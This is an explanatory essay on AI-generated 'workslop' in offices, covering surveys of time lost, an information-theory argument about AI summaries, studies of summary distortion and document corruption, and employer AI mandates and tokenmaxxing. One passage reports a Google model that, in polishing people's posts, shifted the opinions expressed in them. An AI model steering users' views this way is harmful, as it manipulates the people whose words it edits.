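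If each reader loses Liebscher's 20 minutes, a saving of 55 minutes would cover two readers but not three. That figure applies to documents that recipients already consider workslop, however, and plenty of AI-written documents cause no trouble. If one in four turned out badly and the rest read as well as human ones, the average extra time would be five minutes, and the firm would gain with up to ten readers. A good AI draft might also be clearer than what its sender would have written, in which case *r* would be negative and everybody would gain. Collins's point about good AI work applies to such drafts.

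The formula counts everyone's minutes equally, but some people's time costs the firm more. If a reader's time costs ten times as much as the writer's, the writer's 55 minutes are worth only five and a half of the reader's. So documents sent up the hierarchy are more likely to lose money than the count of minutes suggests.

The sum also changes when the sender would otherwise have written nothing. The sender then saves no time and spends five minutes on the AI draft, so *W* is −5, and every minute of reading is extra too. Such a document can be worth sending only if it tells readers something they can use, which the sum doesn't count. By Roslansky's account, his document failed this test too.

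### Later surveys

Surveys since 2025 broadly agree that the problem is common, though they measure different things. Founder Reports, a business website, asked about fixing coworkers' AI-reliant work. Agarwal and colleagues used an anonymous staff survey at the software company JetBrains. The automation company Zapier commissioned a third survey, which Boulette (2026) wrote up for its website in *Most workers spend 3+ hours per week cleaning up AI workslop*.

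| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Founder Reports, April 2026 | 2,078 employed US adults from Prolific, an online panel | 45% had fixed or redone a coworker's work that relied too heavily on AI |
| JetBrains (Agarwal and colleagues), summer 2026 | 299 employees of one company | 55% had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated; the mean cost was 1.6 hours a week |
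| Zapier (Boulette), November 2025 | 1,100 US AI users at companies with at least 250 employees | An average of 4.5 hours a week went on revising or redoing AI output |

The 45% from Founder Reports and BetterUp's 40% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show growth. BetterUp counted anyone who had received workslop within a single month, while the newer Founder Reports survey counted only people who had repaired or redone something, on any occasion they remembered. The radio station Q92.3 published a more useful breakdown of the 45% on its website. Only 7% of workers said they fixed such work regularly, while 22% had done it a few times and 16% once or twice, so for most of those affected it is an occasional nuisance.

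The Founder Reports survey probably overrepresents people who use AI. In it, 89% of respondents had used AI for work, whereas Jacobs cites a Gallup estimate that 40% of US employees used it in their jobs at least a few times a year. AI use grew between the two surveys, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The skew matters because people who used AI daily were more likely to have fixed a coworker's AI work (59%). They may work in offices where everyone uses AI, or be better at recognising its output. Founder Reports appears to have less to sell than BetterUp, though a striking number would still bring attention to its website.

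Senior people reported doing more of this repair work. In the Founder Reports survey, 63% of top executives and vice presidents had done it, compared with 38% of employees who don't manage anyone. At JetBrains, 73% of team leads had handled suspected AI material, compared with 50% of other staff, and the team leads reported no greater benefit from AI in return. Part of the difference must exist because checking other people's work is a large part of a manager's job. Even so, these results suggest that Roslansky's experience is more typical of someone in his position than of office workers in general.

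The JetBrains survey is the most informative of the three about time, because employees estimated both how much time their own AI tools saved them and how much they lost to colleagues' AI material. Technical staff evaluating the coding agents they used reported a median saving of ten hours in the past week. The mean of 1.6 hours spent on colleagues' material looks modest in comparison, though one figure can't be subtracted from the other because they are different kinds of average and describe different groups. In software, at least, people who both send and receive AI work may well save more time than they lose, which supports Collins's complaint about counting only the losses.

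The implications for documents are less clear. Technical staff mentioned writing in only 23% of their evaluations of the agents, and a planning proposal can't be tested the way a program can. The 1.6 hours also include time spent on anything employees suspected was AI-generated, whether or not it was bad. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so it has no obvious interest in finding that AI output wastes people's time. But only 412 employees, about 16% of the staff, took the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

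Zapier's figure of 4.5 hours a week is the least relevant to the problem Roslansky describes, although the survey's headline uses the word "workslop." Respondents were reporting time spent revising AI output in general, much of which they had probably requested themselves. A worker who spends an hour correcting an AI draft before sending it saves the recipient from having to correct it. Employees with AI training spent five hours a week correcting AI output and untrained employees only two, yet 94% of the trained group said AI made them more productive, compared with 69% of the untrained group. Long hours of correction seem to be mostly a sign of heavy use.

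Zapier (2026) surveyed only people who already used AI and did not weight the results to match the wider workforce. It also advises employers to invest in "orchestration platforms", software that connects AI tools into workflows, which Zapier sells.

Other vendors' surveys also mostly concern the time users spend on their own AI output. Workday's *The Workslop Crisis* reports that about four of every ten hours saved go back into correcting and clarifying AI output. *AI saves workers 11 hours, but botsitting eats gains* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 6,000 workers by Glean, another seller of workplace AI. The workers believed that AI saved them about 11 hours a week but lost much of that time to checking and fixing. These figures bear on *W*. If corrections took up four-tenths of the planning manager's 55 minutes, she would save 33, and that saving would be gone once her eight readers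 each spent about four extra minutes.

One survey can't say anything about how common workslop is. Zety, which sells a résumé builder, questioned 1,000 employees who had all encountered it. (Zety also dates the survey to January 2025, eight months before the word became public, presumably by mistake for 2026.)

*What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) found that 187 of the Microsoft employees who responded, or 18.9%, also described AI as moving work to recipients.

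All these surveys depend on what people remember or believe, and Microsoft's Copilot trial couldn't separate reading email from writing it. Recipients are easier to observe directly in software development, where a company's systems record when one engineer reviews another's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a company that had told its engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed. The number rose 2.09-fold, and the researchers concluded that human attention and judgment had become the bottleneck. But review records usually show when a reviewer responded, not how long they spent reading, and most companies don't have even response times for office memos.

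## What is left when AI summarises an AI-written document

A recipient can save time by having an AI summarise a long document. But the summary can't restore anything the sender left out of the prompt, and it may lose some of what the sender put in. A short result from information theory shows why, although it doesn't rule out the model adding something of its own.

### From three lines to five points

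Suppose the manager who wants to move annual planning types three lines into Copilot. The first asks for a proposal to move planning from December to October. The second gives her reason, which is that the December round clashes with the year-end accounts. The third names the readers, the eight department heads. Copilot returns 1,200 words under neat headings, and she sends them out unedited. One department head asks his own AI for a summary and gets five points:

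1. Annual planning should move from December to October.
2. The December round clashes with the year-end accounts.
3. Planning earlier would give departments more time to prepare.
4. Some figures would be less complete in October, so departments should communicate early.
5. The next step is to agree on a timetable.

The first two points come from the prompt. The other three would suit almost any proposal to do a task two months earlier, and the department head could have guessed them. If she had sent him the three lines, he would have learned as much about her reasons in ten seconds.

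The manager also knows that the sales team can't produce a reliable forecast until one particular week in October, and the new calendar depends on it. She has known this for so long that she didn't think to type it, so the department head won't find it in either the summary or the full document.

### The data-processing inequality

Let *M* be what the manager knows, *P* her prompt, *D* the document and *S* the summary. Information theorists measure how much one thing reveals about another with a quantity called mutual information:

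*I*(*X*;*Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X*|*Y*).

Here *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X* before someone learns *Y*, and *H*(*X*|*Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose the department heads think the sales forecast is equally likely to be ready in any of four weeks in October. Learning the right week gives them two bits of information. If the manager's prompt names the week, it carries both bits. If she writes only "the second half of October", it carries one, and if she doesn't mention the forecast, it carries none.

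In the simplest version of the loop, each step uses only the result of the step before. The manager's knowledge shapes the prompt, the first model turns the prompt into the document, and the second model turns the document into the summary. The data-processing inequality then applies:

*I*(*M*;*S*) ≤ *I*(*M*;*D*) ≤ *I*(*M*;*P*).

The summary can't contain more of what the manager knows than the document does, and the document can't contain more than the prompt does. The model might still write that the forecast will be ready in the second week, but that would be a guess, and readers who believed it would be worse off than readers given no date.

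The proof is short. The information that the prompt and the document together carry about *M* can be added up in two orders, starting with either one:

*I*(*M*;*P*) + *I*(*M*;*D*|*P*) = *I*(*M*;*D*) + *I*(*M*;*P*|*D*).

The second term on the left is the information the document adds about *M* for someone who already has the prompt. It is zero, because the model had only the prompt to work from. The last term on the right can't be negative, so *I*(*M*;*D*) can't be larger than *I*(*M*;*P*). By the same argument, the summary can't contain more information about *M* than the document does.

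At best, the recipient learns everything the prompt revealed about the manager's knowledge. The summary will often lose a little of that, because the second model can't reliably separate what came from her from what the first model added.

A human assistant who wrote the proposal from the same three lines would face this limit too. Either the assistant or the AI could get around it by asking the manager when the sales forecast would be ready, because the answer would become part of the prompt.

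### What the inequality leaves out

Copilot often has more to work from than the prompt, because it can search the company's files. If last year's emails mention the sales forecast, the right week could reach the document without the manager typing it. Writing *F* for those files, the limit becomes

*I*(*M*;*D*) ≤ *I*(*M*;*P*,*F*).

Her edits would raise the limit further, and even choosing between drafts passes on some of her judgement. If she asks for five drafts and picks one, her choice can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information. That is far less than she could say in a sentence, but it could matter a lot if one of the drafts was badly wrong.

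A bigger limitation is that the inequality covers only what the document reveals about *the manager's* knowledge. The model may add something useful from its training, such as a suggestion to fix the budget in October but revise the sales figures in January. Even from a three-line prompt, current models can produce ideas that are new to both the sender and the recipient. Roslansky's complaint that he found no "new thinking" was a judgement about one document, and he could not have deduced it from information theory.

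Still, a recipient with access to the same model could probably have got the January suggestion by asking for it. The manager adds something if she checks whether the suggestion would work at her company.

Bits are also a poor measure of usefulness. A summary can't contain more information about the manager's knowledge than the document it summarises, but someone with two minutes may learn more from five points than from the first 300 words of a padded proposal. Shorter texts aren't always easier to read, though. *Not too long do read* (2025) tested very short AI summaries of scientific papers and found that the summaries varied widely in length and could be less readable than the papers' abstracts.

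### What summaries drop and distort

When a summary contains nothing new, either the document had nothing new in it or the summary left out what was new. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell which. Roslansky had read the document, so the first explanation is more likely in his case.

In the largest test of how summaries distort their sources, Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three ways a summary can broaden a finding: dropping the numbers, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general; changing the past tense to the present; and turning a description into a recommendation. In an office, a summary might shorten "two of three teams finished early with October planning"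 to "October planning saves time".

Three of the newer models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, broadened conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. The Claude models did so least often. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the model to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80.

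People also overgeneralise when they summarise research, so Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models with experts who write summaries for doctors. On average, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts, but they varied widely by model. They were about twice as high for GPT-4 Turbo and about 29 times as high for DeepSeek.

These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee counted changing "the drug reduced pain" to "the drug reduces pain" as broadening, and many readers would hardly notice the difference. They also didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. But dropped qualifications matter in an office too, since a phrase like "if sales can deliver by the 14th" may be the most useful part of a proposal.

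Newer models seem to invent less, but they still leave things out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) describes a test in which models answered questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no factual distortions in 75 answers each, while the small model GPT-5 Nano made seven. Omissions were common, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most. The models also tended to omit the same information, so having a second AI check the first one's summary might not restore it. But these were long answers to specific questions, and a five-point summary has to leave out much more.

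How much this matters depends on how many people let an AI do their reading. In July 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 1,106 employed American adults. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 39% of those who read documents for work used AI for some of that reading, and fewer than 7% left all or nearly all of it to AI. So most people who use AI for reading still do part of it themselves, as Roslansky did.

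In the same survey, 5.7% of respondents said that AI now did all or most of the document reading that they or their team had once handed to a coworker or contractor. An AI summary may therefore replace a colleague's summary, which would also have left things out. Across all ten tasks in the survey, workers used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. Epoch AI did not ask who or what had written the documents, so we can't tell from this survey how often AI both wrote and read a document.

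### What repeated rewriting does

Office documents often go through more than two steps, and small errors can build up across them. One colleague may ask an AI to shorten the manager's proposal, another may have it rewritten for the board, and a third may turn it into slides.

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, tested this by having models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One news story was originally about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car. In the version produced after ten trips through Thai, a bus was fined. In the version after 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for colliding with a rock.

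Translating through French did much less damage than translating through Thai. Chains that passed through four foreign languages in each round did worst, and by the tenth round the original text supported only about 5% of the claims in the latest version. Mohamed and colleagues also asked models to rephrase 30 news articles while keeping their full meaning, which is closer to what people do in offices. Factual accuracy declined in that test too, though more steadily.

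Almost nobody rewrites a memo 100 times, and the models in these tests were small even for 2025. The damage was also partly avoidable, since stricter instructions preserved more of the facts, as did a very low "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. With hardly any randomness, accuracy in the French chain slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

Three Microsoft researchers ran a more demanding test on stronger models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026). They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make edits and then undo them. For example, a model might split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them again. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference was damage. After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or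 corrupted about 25% of the content on average.

| Model | Content intact after 2 edits | Content intact after 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% |

The manager's proposal would probably fare better because it is short. Its 1,200 words come to roughly 1,600 tokens. In documents of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, GPT 5.4 kept 97% to 98% of the content after two edits and about 90% after 20. In 10,000-token documents, it kept only 60% after 20 edits. But models generally did worse on ordinary prose than on computer code.

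Most of the damage came from a few edits that each ruined at least a tenth of a document, while many others did almost none. Weaker models mostly deleted material, but the best ones more often kept it and introduced errors. Those errors could be harder for a recipient to spot, since an incorrect date can still look plausible.

Models are quickly getting better at handling documents without corrupting them. GPT 4o and GPT 5.4 are only 16 months apart, and stronger models have come out since. When AI drafts a document once and summarises it once, accidental corruption is already a minor worry compared with the information the sender never typed. Corruption matters more when several people revise a document with AI over weeks.

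### The "ocean of sameness"

Roslansky also worried that everything would start to sound alike, and the information argument gives some reason to expect this. When a prompt is three lines long, most of the document has to come from the model, so two managers with similar prompts will get similar proposals even if they know different things.

Researchers were studying the problem before Roslansky wrote about it. In a 2024 experiment, Doshi and Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Compared with stories by writers who worked alone, readers rated these stories more highly, but they were also more similar to one another.

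The most prominent recent evidence comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The study had each model answer 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, 50 times each. Software then turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two answers score 1 if their lists point in the same direction, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

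Those scores are less striking with a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues noted that random pairs of answers score only 0.1 to 0.2, but those pairs have little in common because they mostly answer different requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs for the same request in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Much of the apparent similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, though some real sameness remains.

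The two groups also disagreed about the best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models write metaphors about time and found two main clusters of answers, rivers and weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues tried 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers used a river, and the rest were spread over many smaller ideas. They argue that this isn't two clusters, which is true, but most of the answers still shared one image. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so the example makes models look more repetitive than they usually are.

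Instructions can somewhat reduce how often models repeat the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers were any good.

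Neither study includes a comparison with people. Humans have compared time to a river since antiquity, so office workers might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that AI had written most of them, so they left the results out.

None of this research used office documents, and a proposal that draws on a department's own files should be more distinctive than a metaphor about time. The experiments make Roslansky's "ocean of sameness" plausible for documents generated from very short prompts, but they don't show that office documents have become more uniform.

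A sender who writes a full draft and asks an AI only to improve it may also lose something. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a small Google model polished people's social media posts on several contested topics. It shifted the opinions in them on every topic, usually towards support, though not on atheism. The instructions could change the direction of the shift. On abortion, the shift towards support weakened and then reversed as the accompanying text became more conservative. A model that polished everyone's comments on the planning proposal might make the objections milder, though nobody has tested that.

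### Whether AI prefers AI-written text

If recipients let an AI choose which documents deserve attention, the AI's preferences matter too. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. They presented each pair in both orders, because models often favour the first option.

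The table shows how often people and models chose the AI-written description.

| Items | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is very large, and people preferred the human-written descriptions. For papers and films, people often liked the AI text too, so part of the models' preference may reflect better writing. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, about six for each kind of item, and the models are now old. Yu (2025) also pointed out in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* that the experiment didn't label the texts, so the models may have been responding to something other than AI authorship.

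*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), a later reanalysis, supports the main result. It recalculated the results from the original counts and tested whether models favour their own writing in particular. The estimated advantage was about two percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, and there was enough data that a five-point advantage would very probably have been detected. So the models seem to share a preference for AI-written text, and a sender could benefit from it without knowing which AI the recipient uses.

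This doesn't apply directly to Roslansky's case, since his AI had only one document to summarise. It could matter for an executive whose assistant software sorts 20 proposals and forwards five. If the preference carries over to newer models and office documents, the software might choose a polished proposal with no forecast date over a rough note that includes this crucial detail.

### When the document becomes a source

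Companies keep their documents, so the loop can continue after the recipient has finished with the summary. Suppose Copilot did guess that the sales forecast would be ready in the second week of October, and the manager saved the proposal in a shared folder. In March, a colleague asks Copilot for a briefing on the planning calendar. The software finds the proposal and passes the relevant passage to the model, which repeats the guessed date, now with a company document as its source.

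By summer, three documents may give the same date. Someone who compares them will find that they agree, although all three dates come from a single guess. The copies add no information about the forecast, but they make a search more likely to return the guess before the sales team's own email.

Matthias Holweg, of Oxford, and Thomas Davenport, of Babson College, named the broader problem "knowledge decay" in Harvard Business Review in June 2026. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* (2026) describes their account, in which errors and thin work build up across departments until employees stop trusting internal documents, and people come to rely on AI where they would once have developed expertise. OODA Loop's *Your AI strategy may be training employees to stop thinking* quotes their warning about "slopification" "at scale and in sequence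 across a business's processes". The sequence matters because each department starts from the previous one's output.

This is reasonable, but still mostly a prediction. As The Next Web notes, Holweg and Davenport drew together existing evidence, and nobody has tested the idea in a controlled study. Tangermann's headline, *Companies That Embraced AI Are Now Rotting Away*, goes well beyond that evidence.

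The Microsoft editing test provides some indirect evidence. Laban and colleagues normally gave the models a few related but unnecessary files along with each document, as a company search might. GPT 5.4 kept 71.5% of the content after 20 edits with those files, and 77.8% without them. The extra files were genuine and didn't contradict anything, so clutter alone did some harm. A folder full of AI-written proposals would add clutter and might also add errors.

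Searching old documents with AI can also help a company remember. Brekke and Yu (2026), in *Why your company keeps forgetting what it knows*, argue that companies store plenty of knowledge but fail to use it in decisions, for instance when an experienced specialist takes a year of parental leave. They think generative AI could help them apply that knowledge. That seems right if the specialist left good notes, but if she left AI-written documents she never checked, her team would be searching text that contains little of what she knew.

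### Model collapse and the publishers' "doom loop"

Model collapse changes the language model itself, unlike Roslansky's loop. Mohamed and colleagues describe it as the gradual loss of rare material when developers train new models on text from older ones.

Rare material can disappear when a model is trained only on another model's output. Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions an unusual accounting practice, and a model trained on those documents mentions it equally often. If developers then train a second model only on 1,000 documents that the first one wrote, the chance that none of them mentions the practice is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, the second model can't learn about it from that data, and neither can a third model trained only on the second's output. Keeping the human documents in the training data would prevent this.

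The two problems could combine if developers trained models on large numbers of AI-written office documents. Windows Central mixed up the two problems and, in the same passage, mentioned a third, which is that AI summaries of web pages take readers away from the people who wrote the pages.

The other Microsoft "doom loop", the one in the New York Times's legal filing, concerns that third problem. Landymore reports that the phrase comes from a document by Brent Hecht, a director of applied science at Microsoft, who expected the loop to hurt both the company's models and the web. Hecht called it "highly unusual" for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers".

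Hecht's loop could make model collapse more likely, because developers would have less new human writing to train on. But the loop depends on money passing between publishers and AI companies, so paying publishers properly might stop it. Those payments would not help the department head with the planning proposal, because the missing information was in a colleague's head.

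## Why employees send AI text they have not worked on

The department heads lacked one fact about the sales forecast, and the manager could have typed it in ten seconds. The researchers who coined "workslop" now blame employers for this kind of omission, and Microsoft's recent history partly supports that view. But people also send unedited AI text when no employer has told them to use AI, so pressure from employers can't be the whole explanation.

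### From the boardroom to the inbox

*Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026) traces the problem to company boards. Directors hope that AI will make up for slow productivity growth, and they press executives to run leaner teams. The executives don't yet know which uses will be worthwhile, so they issue mandates to use AI without saying what for. Employees already short of time then use AI mainly to show they have complied, and their colleagues have to deal with the results.

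Suppose the board of the planning manager's company asks what it is getting for its Copilot licences, and the chief executive responds by telling every department to use Copilot daily. The manager's boss doesn't know which of her tasks it suits, but he will ask about it at her next review. She had planned to suggest the October change in a three-line email. Because of the mandate, she instead has Copilot turn those lines into a 1,200-word proposal that she can mention at the review.

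The evidence for this account comes from the same survey of 1,150 American employees that introduced the term "workslop". Forty-one percent said their leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving them detailed instructions or the understanding they needed to apply it to particular tasks. Some leaders were unhappy too. A company president felt pushed to spread AI use "with no clear vision". An executive vice president at another company wrote that "quantity and 'use of AI' is prized more than quality and effectiveness", and was looking for another job. These are a few quotations from a large survey, but executives have little reason to invent complaints about a policy they are carrying out.

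Niederhoffer and colleagues also point to a longer decline in qualities such as focus and strategic planning, which have fallen by 2% to 6% since 2020 in BetterUp's data on more than 400,000 employees. That is a small change given that more than half of the surveyed employees admit to the habit, and some of the decline may have come before ChatGPT.

### How many people admit it

Fifty-three percent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI work they sent to colleagues was poor, compared with 18% of AI users in earlier coverage. Even if the 53% figure covers all employees, that doesn't explain the gap, because people who never use AI can't have sent bad AI work, and excluding them wouldn't lower the percentage.

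The 53% is probably higher because its threshold is lower: it includes people who sent one lazy email among a hundred good ones. One in ten respondents told Niederhoffer and colleagues that at least half of the AI work they sent was poor. That figure is the better guide to how many people do this habitually, and the 53% to how many have occasional lapses.

### What the survey can't show about causes

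Niederhoffer and colleagues don't report how much more poor AI work people with vague instructions sent than people with clear ones. Without that comparison, the 41% and the 53% are little evidence of a link between vague instructions and poor work. Even if the two were unrelated, about 22% of employees would have had vague instructions and sent poor work (0.41 × 0.53 ≈ 0.22). The share who remembered receiving workslop is also 41%, but they aren't necessarily the same people.

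Even a clear correlation would not establish the cause. A struggling company might cut staff and order everyone to use AI in the same month, and the cuts, rather than the order, could make people careless. A mandate could also increase the number of bad documents by increasing the number of AI documents. If an employee goes from 10 AI documents a month to 20 and one in ten is still bad, her colleagues will get two bad documents a month instead of one, although she is no more careless.

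Respondents' main reason for sending poor work was that they felt stretched too thin, which is easier to tell a researcher than that they didn't make the effort. Niederhoffer and colleagues regard blaming the sender as a well-known psychological mistake, in which people put behaviour down to someone's character and overlook the situation. They have a point, but people explaining their own lapses tend to make the opposite mistake and give too much weight to their circumstances. Blaming the situation also suits BetterUp, whose chief executive, Robichaux, is one of the three authors.

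### Microsoft's "no longer optional" memo

In June 2025 Julia Liuson, the president of Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers that "using AI is no longer optional" and that it was "core to every role and every level". Business Insider obtained the email, and Davis (2025) summarised it for Entrepreneur in *‘No Longer Optional’*. She told managers to make AI use part of their "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact". Microsoft was also considering a formal measure of AI use for performance reviews in the following financial year, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

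UNLEASH's *‘AI is no longer optional’ at Microsoft* (2025) described the memo as the company's move to mandate AI at work, but Liuson ran only one division, which builds tools for programmers. People who build AI tools have a good reason to use them that accountants don't. The memo also mentioned "impact", so a sensible manager could have followed it by asking what AI had helped someone achieve, while a less sensible one could have asked only whether people were using it, which is much easier to check.

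### Tokenmaxxing

Some employers or their staff then began counting AI use in tokens. This encouraged "tokenmaxxing", which means using as much AI as possible because use itself brings credit or admiration. In April 2026, Gergely reported in *The Pulse*, an issue of The Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, that developers at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce were deliberately wasting tokens to reach usage figures they treated as targets.

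An employee at Meta built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 staff and gave heavy AI users titles such as "Token Legend" (听雨, 2026, *微软叫停Tokenmaxxing！预算卡死，超限自负*, roughly "Microsoft calls a halt to tokenmaxxing! Budgets are fixed, and overspending is your own problem"). Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion tokens in 30 days. That would have cost $900 million at Anthropic's list prices, although *The Pulse* (2026) notes that Meta probably gets a discount. Meta dropped the leaderboard after people mocked it on social media.

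Amazon had its own ranking, KiroRank, which scored employees on how much they used Kiro, the company's AI development platform. Some employees had AI agents do pointless tasks to raise their scores, and token use grew without a matching increase in code. Amazon closed the ranking at the end of May, and Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, asked staff not to use AI for its own sake.

KiroRank is the clearest case of a ranking that led people to use AI for show. Overwork doesn't explain it well, since inventing pointless tasks for an agent is extra work. But those tasks mostly wasted computing time, and an employee who wants a higher score doesn't need to send the output to a colleague. The case is therefore weaker evidence of why people send each other bad documents.

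Vendors also encouraged heavy use. In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would be deeply worried if an engineer earning $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens. Nvidia benefits when engineers use more tokens, as 听雨 observes.

Microsoft has had an internal token leaderboard since January 2026, according to a digest of The Pragmatic Engineer (2026). The top five included some of the company's most senior engineers, who traditionally write little code, and vice presidents who spend most of the day in meetings made the top 10 to 20. The digest presents this as proof that the ranking doesn't measure productive engineering, but a senior engineer with agents running in the background could use many tokens on real work. Junior staff who looked at the ranking would still have seen their bosses near the top, and could have concluded that the company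 valued heavy AI use.

In June, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned against tokenmaxxing on the podcast Hard Fork and admitted to doing it himself. "I'm like a token-maxer too. So it is addictive," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella admits he's a token-maxer, too*. He argued that the cost of extra tokens has to match the productivity they bring, and that people shouldn't use the most powerful models for everyday problems. Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly*, took the remarks as a message to Microsoft's staff.

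Microsoft turned this into policy over the summer. From July, each business unit had a target for its token spending, though the company hasn't published the amounts. At the end of that month Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote in *Optimizing the frontier* (2026) that the industry's next big focus would be "token efficiency". Then in early August 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* revealed an email from Jay Parikh, another executive vice president. Parikh wanted staff to concentrate on results for customers and the business, and to manage tokens with "the same discipline we apply to every other critical resource". (ITPro's *Microsoft has joined the growing list of companies cracking down on ‘tokenmaxxing’* misprints the key sentence as "Tokenmaxxing is now what we are optimizing for".)

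Microsoft also made a cheaper model, GPT-5.6, the internal default, and employees could look up their own spending. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* attributed the changes to rising costs. Neither the budgets nor the cheaper model would make employees read a draft before sending it.

*'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026) covered the email on 5 August, 16 days before Roslansky posted his complaint. Roslansky's phrase "a very expensive way to avoid writing and reading" fits the mood at the company that month, although he didn't mention tokens or budgets.

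### The $28,000 month

At the end of August, TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* cited figures from a spreadsheet in which Microsoft employees share their pay and, since this year, their AI use. One worker reported using $28,000 worth of tokens in 28 days, while the median was about $300 a month.

Only about 350 of more than 223,000 employees had filled in the AI column. They chose to take part and entered their own numbers, so the $28,000 could be a genuine extreme or a typing error. It was also unusual for that worker's division, Customer and Partner Solutions, which had the lowest median, at $134. CoreAI, the division that Parikh runs, had the highest, at $975. People who share their pay in a spreadsheet may differ from their colleagues in other ways, and heavy AI users may have been more willing to report a figure.

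Documents can account for very little of this spending. Meta's figures work out to about $15 per million tokens ($900 million divided by 60.2 trillion). At that price, writing the planning manager's proposal, which is about 1,600 tokens long, would cost a little over two cents. If Copilot first read 30,000 tokens of company files, the total would be less than 50 cents, so $28,000 would pay for more than 56,000 proposals in 28 days.

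Programming uses far more tokens, because an agent may read large amounts of code, change it, run tests and try again for hours. Fernholz, a guest on WBUR's *Tokenmaxxing* (2026), said software engineering tools are what people want to spend money on. Parikh's email was also about GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers.

The token figures are therefore indirect evidence about Roslansky's complaint. They show that employees respond when a company ranks AI use, but someone trying to climb a token leaderboard would gain almost nothing by writing memos. If an employer instead counted the days on which each person used AI, a memo that cost two cents to generate would earn as much credit as a whole day of programming with an agent.

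### The workers' letter

In the autumn, a group of current and former Microsoft employees complained in an open letter that the company was still pushing AI on them. Sakshi Post's *Microsoft Employees Revolt Against AI* (2026) reports that the letter, signed "Concerned Microsoft Workers", began circulating inside the company before 26 October, when Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 people. The New York Times brought the letter to wider attention on 6 November. *Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) quotes its central claim: "Enforced adoption of AI tools is making our morale, work, and products worse."

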